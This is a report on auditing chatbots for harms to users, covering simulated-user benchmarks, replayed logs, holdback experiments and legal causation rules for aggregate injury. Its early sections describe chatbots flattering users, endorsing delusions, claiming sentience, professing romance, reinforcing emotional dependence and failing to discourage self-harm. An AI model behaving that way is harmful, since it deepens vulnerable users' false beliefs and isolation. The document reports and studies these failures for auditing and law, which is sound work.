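*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Benchmarks normally reach a model through its API, the connection that other programs use, but here research assistants also pasted the simulated user's messages into the ChatGPT website by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. An auditor who tests only the API could therefore overestimate or underestimate the harmful behaviour on the website. Averages also hid a difference in timing. On the website, both models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so most at turn 4 and less thereafter, while GPT-5 did so increasingly towards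 the end, when the user was in deeper trouble.

Using real logs avoids the problem of an invented user. Moore and colleagues collected the logs of 19 harmed users and found that chatbots' claims to be sentient and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations, though such messages may have kept people talking. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned the logs of 18 users into a test. They gave a model a real conversation up to some point, scored its next reply, discarded that reply and moved on to the next point in the log. Most of the test used stretches of up to 20 messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

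A replay is limited because the user can't react to the new model's replies. If the new model had objected at message three, the real person might have calmed down or left. The replay may also understate the danger. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in 50% of its new replies, compared with 86% in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. One reason is that the researchers had deliberately picked harmful stretches, which a second attempt would rarely match. Another may be that the replay lacked the original product's memory and hidden instructions.

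The first tests of how chatbots respond to people seeking companionship used single messages. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) used 368 messages written by three language models. In one, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. Every model tested encouraged companionship more often than it set boundaries. But single-message tests can't measure whether a model sets fewer boundaries as a user grows attached.

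*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in conversations of up to 12 turns. One of its four characters is a recently widowed retiree who starts with small talk. In some conversations he comes to treat the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in his life, and in the control version he doesn't. Six of the eight models reinforced the attachment significantly more when the user became more attached in every way the researchers tested. One Grok model told a user, "Yes, come to me first—I'm always here, 24/7, no appointments," which a reviewer who saw only that sentence might take for customer service.

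The two models that didn't change and the main judge were all Claude models. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models almost identically but reached a different verdict on 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The worst model scored 7.1 times as high as the best according to the first judge and 2.4 times as high according to the second. An auditor can therefore use such a test to choose between two models, but a threshold for action is meaningless unless the auditor specifies the judge.

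Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) scored ten models on 48,540 conversations in the broadest benchmark, *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, but no conversation was longer than six turns. In tests for harmful behaviour, the models avoided it 53.1% of the time, but only 16.3% of the time in the tests on learning, where they tended to do students' work for them. Six-turn conversations would miss most of the late collapses that Tang and colleagues found.

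Experts who read a sample of the ImpactBench conversations rated 81% of the simulated users somewhat or very realistic, but thought 71% put significant or extreme pressure on the model. A simulated user can write plausibly and still behave as few real users do. The one in the delusion tests claimed to be in an ambulance and then at the hospital while chatting throughout, and ChatGPT went along with it. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) notes that simulated users often lose track of their goals in long conversations, which this kind of audit needs. *AI Psychosis* (2026) modelled its simulated users on real people's Reddit posts. That makes the wording more lifelike, but a person's posts don't show how they would respond to a flattering chatbot. Above all, simulated users can't show whether a chatbot leads people to neglect their friends,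 so an auditor still needs evidence about people.

### Analysing real conversations

A provider has records of real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from about a week in December 2025. The researchers looked for signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, or that users were handing over moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated these signs in the rest from "none" to "severe" and described what happened in each conversation. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, so the researchers could study patterns without reading people's chats.

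About 0.076% of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. In 0.048%, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Milder cases were much more common. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. This estimate assumes that other chatbots and their users resemble Claude and its users.

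The ratings are also less precise than they seem. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "severe" counts as agreeing with a rating of "moderate". When severe cases are this rare, a few such errors can change the measured rate of severe cases a lot.

The study's main limitation for detecting aggregate harm is that it rated each conversation separately, which the researchers attribute to privacy restrictions. A woman who opens a new chat every evening for a month to ask whether she should leave her husband might appear as thirty mild conversations. The rate also doesn't show how many people are affected. If everyone had 30 conversations a month, a rate of 0.076% of conversations could mean that 0.076% of users were affected in every conversation, or that 2.3% were affected in one conversation each.

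Causes are also hard to identify from records. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, most sharply around June, shortly after Anthropic released new models. But the rise was gradual, and it may have happened because different people were leaving ratings or because users had started confiding more. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause. They also found that users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, so satisfaction scores would mislead an auditor.

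### Why most alarms would be false

OpenAI's figure of 0.15% comes with a warning that, for such rare conversations, small differences in measurement can change the result considerably. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a monitor looks for a condition that affects 0.15% of users. It has 90% sensitivity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who have the condition, and 99% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 99% of those who don't. Among 100,000 users:

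- 150 have the condition, and the monitor flags 135 of them.
- 99,850 don't have it, and the monitor flags about 999 of them.

Of the 1,134 people flagged, only 135 (about 12%) have the condition. With 800 million weekly users, the monitor would wrongly flag about 8 million people a week. That might be acceptable if flagged users only received a suggestion to take a break, but not if the provider locked their accounts or called their relatives.

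A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share to 92% if its mistakes were independent of the first monitor's, but they probably wouldn't be. For example, a novelist drafting a love story with a chatbot could cause errors in both.

The monitor would also flag 1.13% of users, more than seven times the true rate. An analyst can correct for that only if they know the specificity very precisely. If they assumed it was 99% when it was actually 98.9%, their corrected estimate would be 0.26% instead of 0.15%. Published rates of rare conditions are therefore rough, and more useful for tracking changes over time, as long as the company keeps the same monitor.

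### Holding a feature back

A provider can run a holdback experiment to find out whether a product changes people's lives. In the memory example, it would randomly choose some users before the release and leave memory off for them for six months or a year. It would survey random samples of both groups at the start and every month or two afterward, asking about evenings with friends, sleep and attempts to cut down on using the assistant. The comparison should include everyone originally assigned, even people who stopped using the assistant, because quitting may be one of the feature's effects. Companies already use holdbacks to measure engagement and revenue, so the main addition is the survey.

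If a company doesn't want to withhold a feature for long, it can stagger the release and use the people still waiting as the comparison group. Facebook unintentionally created such a comparison when it spread to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin, 2022) compared surveys of students at colleges that already had Facebook with surveys at colleges still waiting for it, and found that its arrival worsened mental health. The first colleges were unusually selective, so the economists compared changes at each college and not just levels. A chatbot company could avoid that complication by choosing the release order at random.

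OpenAI has already linked records to surveys. Alongside the MIT trial in 2025, it analysed more than 3 million conversations for emotional content and surveyed over 4,000 users. But it did not withhold anything from a random group of users for comparison, so it could not establish whether ChatGPT had caused the differences between users.

The experiment should start with people who have never had the feature, because removing it from existing users can miss a lasting effect, as turning off X's algorithmic feed did. Detecting a harm of half a standard deviation in 2% of users takes about 157,000 respondents per group. If one user in twenty answers the survey, each group needs 3.1 million users. That is 0.4% of an 800-million-user product but more than most companion apps could spare. People who love the new memory feature may also be more willing to answer, which would make the group that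 has it look happier than it is.

Some users will object to being part of an experiment, and their objection is fair if the company conceals the experiment. But releasing an untested feature to everyone is also an experiment, just without a comparison group.

### What can defeat an audit

Outside auditors usually have no logs. They can test the product with simulated users or ask people to donate their transcripts. Moore and colleagues collected donated transcripts, partly through a support group. Such transcripts show in detail how conversations go wrong, but not how often.

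Even complete logs leave out most of what matters, such as why someone who talked to a chatbot for six hours a day suddenly stopped. They may have recovered, or they may be in hospital. Surveys can supply some of this information, although the people worst affected are probably the least likely to answer.

The system may also change during the audit. Kirgis and colleagues compared their GPT-5 results from October 2025 with earlier results from August, from the same API under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as protective behaviour, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. This change was an improvement, but if the next update undid it, the October audit would be as outdated as the August one. An auditor should ask the provider to keep the tested version available, record every update and repeat a short version of the test after each one.

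When people use several chatbots, a holdback at one company tends to underestimate the harm, because users who don't have memory in one assistant can get it in another. The survey should at least ask about other products. Measuring the combined effect of all these products requires a study independent of any provider, like the one in which Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services at once.

Companies will also learn to satisfy whatever the auditor measures. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) warns that many tests of sycophancy treat any acknowledgment of a user's feelings as a failure. A company could improve its score on such a test by making its model cold, which wouldn't help someone whose friends have just humiliated them. *FIGS* therefore scores honesty and appropriate sympathy separately, and it found that models told to prioritise accuracy did become cold and paternalistic. *CompanionBench*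 (2026) found the opposite problem in models built for role-play, which were the most immersive but ranked near the bottom on companionship. An auditor can also keep some test conversations secret and check every year or so whether higher scores are associated with better lives for users.

### Asking users, and watching them

In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (August 2026), Cha argued that auditors rely too much on simulations without memory. A personalised system behaves differently with each user, and two people from the same group may reasonably disagree about whether a reply harmed them. People also change their minds, as when someone welcomes recipes from their own culture at first but later feels that the chatbot is stereotyping them. Cha would let users mark a reply as harmful during the conversation, optionally explain why,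 and adopt or reject descriptions of harm that other users have written.

User reports would help with dependence, because people often notice that they can't stop. They are much less promising for belief drift. Cha deliberately considers only harms that users can recognise and report, and someone who has come to believe a falsehood usually doesn't feel harmed. In the Claude records, most users who appeared to have adopted a false belief went on believing it and expressed no regret. Friends and relatives may notice sooner, so an audit could let them report problems too.

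Cha also rejects the idea that a system could learn what harms each user by observing them for long enough. The people the default settings suit worst would have to make the most corrections and reveal the most about themselves. Reporting should therefore be voluntary, and nobody's safety should depend on it.

The privacy objection applies even more strongly to monitoring. To detect dependence, a provider has to link months of one person's conversations, which may cover their marriage, health and sexuality. That file would be valuable to hackers, advertisers, police and divorce lawyers. People who know a company keeps such files may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the monitor would then miss the users who most need help. Removing names isn't enough, because longer records reveal more about a harm but also make the person easier to recognise. *DelusionEval* checked its 20-message stretches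 by hand for identifying details but didn't release longer ones because they couldn't be reliably anonymised.

A provider can make the audit less intrusive. It could rate each conversation when it ends, keep only the rating, and delete the ratings after a few months. It could also follow only a small random sample of users who agree to take part. A holdback experiment is even less intrusive, because it compares the survey answers of two groups and nobody has to read a conversation. It is therefore the best way to test whether a feature harms people on average. Continuous monitoring of individuals is harder to justify, and a provider that wants to do it should first show that it can help the people it flags.

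| Method | Dependence | Belief drift | Radicalisation | Tiny effects on many users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Finds replies that encourage it | Finds agreement that grows over a conversation | Finds replies that encourage extremist characters | Finds a lean in the replies, not its effect |
| Replayed real conversations | Finds replies that deepen attachment | Finds replies that endorse a delusion | Only if the logs include such cases | No |
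| Records, one conversation at a time | Finds users who say they can't cope without the chatbot | Finds users who state false beliefs | Finds stated intentions, with many false alarms | Finds a lean in the replies, not its effect |
| Records linked over months | Finds growing reliance, but not its cause | Finds changing views, but not their cause | Finds growing extremism, with many false alarms | No, without a comparison group |
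| Holdback or staggered release with surveys | Yes, if large enough | Yes, if the survey asks about the belief | Probably too rare to detect | Yes, if large enough |
| Reports from users and relatives | Yes, when someone notices | Mostly from relatives | Mostly from relatives | No |

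## Proving causation in law when many small acts caused the injury

A holdback experiment can show that a feature harms one user in fifty, but it usually can't identify those users. A court awarding damages has to decide whether the feature harmed a particular person. It normally applies the but-for test, under which the defendant's wrongful conduct caused an injury if the claimant would not have suffered it otherwise. In English and American civil cases, the claimant has to show that this is more likely than not.

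The but-for test gives absurd results when several causes were each sufficient, or when many causes together were more than sufficient. Each of Parfit's two gunmen could point out that the other's bullet would have killed the man anyway. In the invented log-odds example, none of the 200 exchanges passes the test on its own.

Courts compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had acted lawfully, so they don't usually have to test exchanges one by one. If the provider was at fault for releasing a model that flatters too readily, the court imagines the same user with a less flattering model, which changes all 200 replies at once. The ordinary test therefore works when one provider's design did all the damage.

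Proof of but-for causation can fail when something else also strengthened the user's false belief, such as an illness, another chatbot, or the parts of the conversation that a better design would not have changed. Suppose avoidable flattery accounted for a quarter of each exchange's effect, and that without it the user's confidence in the belief would have reached 69% instead of 86%. If the user cancels a vaccination once that confidence passes 50%, they would have cancelled anyway, so the provider wins even though its fault produced a quarter of the effect.

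### Dust from two machines

Courts first relaxed the causation test for workers who had breathed dust for years. The leading English and Scottish authority is the House of Lords' decision in *Bonnington Castings Ltd v Wardlaw* (1956). Wardlaw spent eight years in the dressing shop of a foundry in Leith and developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from silica dust. Some of the dust came from pneumatic hammers. Nobody then knew how to contain that dust, so the employer was not at fault for it. The rest came from swing grinders, whose extraction ducts the employer had allowed to clog, in breach of safety regulations.

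The Scottish courts had made the employer prove that dust from the grinders had not caused the disease. Lord Reid put the burden back on Wardlaw, but required him to prove only that the breach "caused or materially contributed to" the injury. All the dust together had caused the disease, and the grinders' share was more than negligible, so Wardlaw kept his £2,000. The House of Lords' *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972) later explained that Wardlaw could succeed even though the grinder dust alone would not have been enough to cause the disease.

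For a chatbot, the hammer dust corresponds to the influence a well-designed assistant would have had, and the grinder dust to the avoidable flattery. The claimant wouldn't have to find a single decisive reply. A contribution of a quarter of the total effect, as in the vaccination example, would be well above negligible.

A defendant can also be liable when the other cause came first. Counsel's *Williams v Bermuda Hospitals Board* describes a patient whose sepsis had begun before the hospital's negligence made it worse. The Privy Council held that successive events can each make a material contribution. A provider therefore can't escape liability merely by showing that its user was already becoming manic.

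The claimant still has to prove that the product can cause this kind of illness, which lawyers call general causation. In *Holmes v Poeton Holdings* (2023), the Court of Appeal accepted that the Bonnington rule could apply to Parkinson's disease, but rejected a factory worker's claim because the evidence didn't show that the solvent he had breathed causes Parkinson's. Claims that a chatbot caused psychosis would face the same difficulty, since most of the evidence on chatbots and delusions is still case histories.

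### When nobody can tell which source did it

McGhee developed dermatitis while working in brick kilns. His employer provided no showers, so he cycled home caked in dust, and the doctors couldn't say whether washing at work would have prevented the disease. Lord Reid considered the possibility that a single abrasion starts the disease and further abrasions only raise the chance of it. According to Gatehouse Law's *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd & Others*, he saw no substantial difference between materially increasing the risk of an injury and materially contributing to it. Kagan's case, in which one unknown act in a thousand triggers the whole harm, has the same structure.

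Thirty years later, the House of Lords considered a harder case in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002). Men had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after working for more than one employer. A single fibre or many fibres might have triggered the cancer, and nobody could tell which employer's asbestos was responsible. The Court of Appeal had dismissed their claims for that reason. The House of Lords reversed that decision and held that an employer was liable if its breach of duty had materially increased the risk of the disease. Under that ruling, a claimant could recover full damages from any such employer, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fairchild reasoning published*.

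The House of Lords limited this in *Barker v Corus UK Ltd* (2006). Barker had three significant exposures to asbestos, one of them while self-employed. The judges decided that an employer in this position is liable for creating a risk and should pay only for its share of the total risk. Within months, Parliament reversed that result for mesothelioma through section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, which the UK Supreme Court applied in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). The approach in *Barker* survives for other diseases. In 2016 the Court of Appeal applied it to a lung cancer claim, and six employers responsible for about 35% of the man's asbestos exposure paid 35% of the damages.

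English judges have kept the Fairchild rule narrow, though it seems to suit a user who falls ill after confiding in three flattering chatbots. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a premature baby went nearly blind after doctors gave him too much oxygen. Four other conditions could also have damaged his sight, and the House of Lords refused to hold the hospital liable merely because it had added a fifth possible cause. The men in Fairchild knew that asbestos had made them ill. A chatbot user who also has a mood disorder and a cannabis habit is closer to the baby in Wilsher, because any of the three could have caused the illness.

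### Whether every exposure counts

American judges often rely on the Restatement of Torts, a summary of the law of injuries. Under its third edition, if a person's combined doses exceed the threshold for a disease and the person then falls ill, each dose received before the illness is a factual cause, even if none was necessary. A separate provision excludes trivial contributions. In the vaccination example, every exchange before the cancellation would count and those after it would not.

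Some asbestos claimants went further, relying on experts who testified that "each and every exposure" above the ordinary background level was a cause of the disease. The Supreme Court of Texas rejected that theory in *Bostic v. Georgia-Pacific Corporation* (2014). Timothy Bostic had helped his father mix and sand drywall compound from the age of five, and died of mesothelioma in 2003. He had also been exposed to asbestos in a glass factory and elsewhere. A jury had assigned 75% of the blame to Georgia-Pacific, which made drywall compound, and the trial court had awarded his family about $11.6 million.

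The judges agreed with the family that they didn't have to prove Bostic would have stayed well without Georgia-Pacific's product, which is often impossible to prove when there are many sources. It was enough that the product was a "substantial factor". But the family had to estimate the dose he got from it and, if they had no direct evidence of causation, show that this dose more than doubled his risk. Even that might not be enough if another source had multiplied the risk by 10,000. The family got nothing because their experts hadn't estimated the dose.

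The majority's best argument is that everyone breathes some asbestos. Under the "every exposure" theory, a background dose of 20 would be harmless, but a dose of 2 from a company on top of a background of 5 would be a cause. The dissenting judge, Debra Lehrmann, accepted that exposure alone doesn't prove causation. But according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas SC rejects 'every exposure' theory in asbestos case*, she thought the majority had misunderstood the experts and that they weren't relying on that theory.

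The chatbot version of the theory is "He used it every day." Dose is intensity multiplied by duration, and a chat log records both far more accurately than anyone can remember childhood building work. An expert could count the flattering replies in each of the 300 hours Allan Brooks spent chatting. Research has not yet connected such a dose to a risk, since the trials so far give no clear answer on whether heavier use does more harm.

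### Identical products and indivisible injuries

California's Supreme Court took another approach to the problem in *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made it, and she couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. The court allowed her to sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market. Each would then pay a share of the damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took.

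Market-share liability fits chatbots badly. Most users know which chatbot they used, and flattery varies between products and even between versions of one product, whereas the DES pills were interchangeable. Market shares can also only settle which company caused an injury, not whether a lonely user would have been just as lonely without any chatbot. Texas rejects market-share liability even for products like asbestos, according to Bostic.

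How much a defendant pays depends on whether the injury is indivisible, meaning that it can't be split into parts traceable to separate causes. In the classic case, *Landers v East Texas Salt Water Disposal Company* (1952), salt water from two companies' broken pipelines killed the fish in a Texas landowner's lake. The loss couldn't be divided between the leaks, so the court made the companies jointly and severally liable, meaning the landowner could collect the whole sum from either. In *Holtby v Brigham & Cowan (Hull) Ltd* (2000), the English Court of Appeal reached the opposite result for asbestosis, which gets worse with each dose of asbestos. The employer had to pay only for its own part, which the judge put at 75%.

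A suicide is an indivisible injury. Psychological illness is harder to classify, but *BAE Systems v Konczak* (2017) suggests how English judges might treat it. A secretary who had already complained of bullying and sexual harassment fell ill after a manager remarked that women take things more emotionally than men. The Court of Appeal saw no rational way to divide the illness between the remark and what came before, and left the employer liable for all of it. A provider that triggers depression in an already distressed user could face the same result.

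### Laws that treat the series as the wrong

Some laws define the wrong as a pattern of conduct, so a court doesn't have to decide whether each act was wrongful. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v Morgan* (2002), Abner Morgan, a Black electrician, complained of years of racist treatment at the rail company Amtrak. Many of the incidents were older than the 300-day limit for filing a complaint. The US Supreme Court held that a sacking or a refused promotion is a separate act with its own deadline, but that a hostile work environment consists of repeated conduct, and a single act may not be unlawful on its own. If one contributing act falls within the deadline, a court can consider the whole series.

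An employee claiming a hostile work environment must show discriminatory conduct severe or pervasive enough to change the conditions of work, but need not show psychological injury. No equivalent law protects chatbot users. A legislature could borrow the idea of pervasiveness to write one, but it would have to define which pervasive chatbot behavior is prohibited, since agreeing with people is not in itself unlawful.

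In England, the Protection from Harassment Act 1997 bans a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment. For a single victim, this means conduct on at least two occasions. A company can't avoid the ban by blaming its software. British Gas repeatedly sent Lisa Ferguson bills and threatening letters after she moved to another supplier. It argued that she should have taken them less seriously because a computer had produced them. In 2009 the Court of Appeal refused to throw out her claim, and Lord Justice Jacob pointed out that real people program the computer.

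Harassment law is hard for a chatbot user to rely on because the conduct has to be oppressive, and flattery is pleasant. Coercive control describes the damage better, because it can involve cutting someone off from friends and family. But the offence under section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 applies only between partners, former partners and relatives. It also requires a serious effect on the victim, such as alarm or distress that substantially disrupts daily life.

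None of these rules requires an intention to harm:

| Rule | What the defendant must have known |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Nothing in particular, if a reasonable company would have foreseen the risk |
| Hostile work environment created by colleagues | The employer knew or should have known, and failed to act |
| Harassment | The defendant knew or ought to have known that the conduct was harassment |
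| Coercive control | The defendant knew or ought to have known that it would have a serious effect |
| EU product liability | Nothing, but a company can escape if nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |

Staff at a chatbot company may neither want nor notice a particular user's decline, but the harassment and coercive control laws apply the standard of a reasonable person with the same information. A provider that stores every conversation has more information than one that keeps no linked records, perhaps for good privacy reasons, so this test could give companies a reason not to look for harm. Negligence law is less forgiving, because a court might find that a reasonable company would have investigated.

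### 23,000 injuries and no successful claimant

Relative risk is the rate of a harm among people exposed to something, divided by the rate among people not exposed. Suppose a chatbot has a relative risk of 1.3 for depression and that the chatbot really is the cause of the increase. For every 100 cases that would have occurred anyway, there are now 130. The share of cases attributable to the chatbot is:

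(1.3 − 1) ÷ 1.3 = 23%

Among 100,000 depressed users, about 23,000 would not have become depressed without the chatbot. But if nothing distinguishes one user from another, each has a 23% chance of being among the 23,000. A court that requires a probability above 50% would dismiss all 100,000 claims. With a relative risk of 2.1, each user's chance would be 52% and every claimant could win, including about 48,000 whom the chatbot hadn't harmed.

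The share passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2, which is the basis for the doubling rule in *Bostic*. The rule goes back to *Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals v Havner* (1997), a Texas case about a drug and birth defects. If 6 people in 1,000 get a disease anyway and 9 in 1,000 get it after taking a drug, the drug probably didn't cause any given case. If more than 12 in 1,000 get it after taking the drug, the drug probably did. The Texas judges also required that the studies be sound and that the claimant resemble the people in them.

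The chatbot trials report average changes in scores, not relative risks, but the changes can be roughly converted into relative risks. Suppose loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a chatbot raises everyone's score by the same amount, and harm means scoring as high as the loneliest 5% did before.

| Rise in everyone's score, in standard deviations | Share of users harmed | Relative risk | Share of cases due to the chatbot |
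|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 5.5% | 1.11 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 6.1% | 1.22 | 18% |
| 0.20 | 7.4% | 1.48 | 33% |
| 0.36 | 10.0% | 2.0 | 50% |

Zhao and colleagues measured an effect on loneliness of 0.10, and Ibrahim and colleagues found in their trial that flattery lowered satisfaction with social life by 0.20. On these assumptions, neither effect comes close to a doubling. An ordinary claimant in Texas would therefore have no case even if a perfect trial confirmed both effects.

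A vulnerable claimant might do better. A relative risk of 1.3 could also mean that the chatbot quadruples the risk for one user in ten and does nothing to the rest. If everyone's original risk was the same, that tenth would account for about 31,000 of the 100,000 cases, and the chatbot would have caused three-quarters of those, the same 23,000 as before. A claimant who could prove that they belonged to that tenth should win, because there would be a 75% chance that the chatbot caused their harm. Providers could use research that identifies vulnerable users to protect them, and courts could use it to decide whom to compensate.

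### Why doubling may be the wrong line

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have argued since the late 1980s that the formula doesn't give the probability that an exposure caused a person's disease. It counts only cases that wouldn't have occurred without the exposure, but an exposure can also help cause a case that would have occurred anyway, by making it occur sooner.

Suppose 100 of a chatbot's users would have had a breakdown during a year anyway, and 130 do. The formula attributes 30 of the 130 to the chatbot, or 23%. But if the chatbot also made 50 of the other 100 break down months earlier, it contributed to 80 of the 130, or 62%. A relative risk of 1.3 is therefore compatible with a probability of causation above 50%. The annual totals are the same in both cases, so choosing between 23% and 62% requires knowing how the harm develops in individuals. The formula also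 misses people the chatbot harmed if it protected an equal number of others.

This is a strong objection to treating a relative risk below 2 as proof that causation is unlikely. But it doesn't give the claimant a better estimate of that probability, and a breakdown that comes three months early may deserve less compensation than one that would otherwise never have happened. In *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000), Greenland and Robins treat this as a reason to reconsider how compensation schemes use such probabilities.

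English law doesn't apply the doubling line to mesothelioma. Enid Costello, whose daughter brought the Sienkiewicz case, had worked in a factory's offices, where light exposure to asbestos raised her risk by 18%. The formula gives a 15% chance that the factory caused her disease, but the UK Supreme Court held the employer liable in full. Barker's rule is fairer for a risk spread over a whole population. If the provider in the depression example paid each of the 100,000 claimants 23% of their loss, it would pay roughly the right total, though most of the money would go to people it hadn't harmed.

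### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault. It replaces a 1985 directive and treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer.

A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the Directive eases this burden. Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The company may have to compile new documents from what it holds, so a judge might order it to produce a table of how often a model flattered the claimant, or the results of an unpublished holdback experiment. Disclosure has to be necessary and proportionate, and judges can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose required evidence,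 the court presumes that the product was defective.

Courts must also presume causation in two situations. The first is when the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The second is when technical or scientific complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The Directive's examples of complexity include machine learning and a causal link that the claimant would have to prove by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The company can rebut either presumption.

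It isn't clear how the presumption would help one of the 100,000 depressed users, because a 23% chance is hard to call "likely". It should help more in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of certainty than in those where 51% is enough. It could matter most for claimants who are probably vulnerable but would struggle to prove it, such as the man in the vulnerable tenth.

The damage must also be serious. The Directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which means a certified condition that affects the person's general health and could require treatment. Depression qualifies, but loneliness and false beliefs don't. Julia Smakman, writing for the think tank CEPA, imagines Alex, who confides in a sympathetic chatbot and grows more anxious and isolated over months until his family gets him professional help. Smakman calls the requirement of a recognised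 illness a high bar for him. Whether Brooks met it might depend on which of the disagreeing clinicians a court believed.

Providers may also have a defence because the Directive doesn't count information as a product. Under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2021 that a newspaper wasn't a defective product even though it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A provider could compare a chatbot's reply to that article. This defence is weaker against aggregate harm than against a single piece of bad advice, because the complaint is about how the software behaves over hundreds of replies. The Directive expressly makes manufacturers responsible for products they design to be capable of developing unexpected behaviour.

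A provider can't avoid liability because a defect arrived with a later update it controlled. It can avoid liability if the most advanced knowledge available to anyone at the time could not have revealed the defect, whatever the provider itself knew. Published trials are therefore evidence against a provider that never ran its own. However, the later release of a less flattering version doesn't by itself prove that the earlier one was defective.

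The Directive applies only to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products, but a product substantially modified by an update or by continuous learning counts as a new product. Lawyers will probably argue about which model updates are substantial, especially when a user's decline began under one version and ended under another.

### Which countries are ready

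EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and many are running late. In late summer, Reed Smith's law-firm alert *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria still had no government bill in parliament on 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

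National laws may differ even though the Directive is supposed to make them uniform. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for complex cases easier to trigger. Finland will also deny companies the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament now disagree about whether to revive such rules. For now, fault-based claims depend on each country's ordinary rules of proof.

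A user in a country that misses the deadline can't normally enforce the Directive directly against a private company, but national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The user may also be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. In Britain, which has left the EU, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still covers only tangible goods, so Alex would have to sue in negligence and prove causation without the Directive's presumptions.

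## What courts have decided about addictive platforms and chatbots

American courts have said more about aggregate harm in social media cases than in chatbot cases. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Instagram and YouTube had harmed a young woman through features that kept her watching, regardless of the content. As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026).

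Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. A girl who stops eating after seeing a thousand posts about dieting usually can't hold Instagram liable for showing her any of them. Claimants in the social media cases therefore sued over infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, which work the same way whatever the posts contain. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, describes this as attacking the architecture instead of the content.

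Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated California cases, accepted the approach in October 2023 by allowing claims about infinite scroll to proceed. But in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2024), she struck out part of the claims about other users' misconduct and dangerous online challenges. Oddly, this means a parent whose child copied one dangerous video may have a weaker case than someone who spent years watching thousands of harmless ones.

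### Fourteen questions for a jury

The woman in the Los Angeles case, known as K.G.M., was 20 at the time of the trial. She started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and testified that as a child she was on social media "all day long" (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). She said she had become addicted and that this had made her mental health worse. She had also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial.

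The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) contains seven questions about Meta, the owner of Instagram:

1. Was Meta negligent in the design or operation of Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Did it know, or should it have known, that users wouldn't realise the danger?
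5. Did it fail to give an adequate warning?
6. Would a reasonable platform designer have given one?
7. Was the lack of a warning a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?

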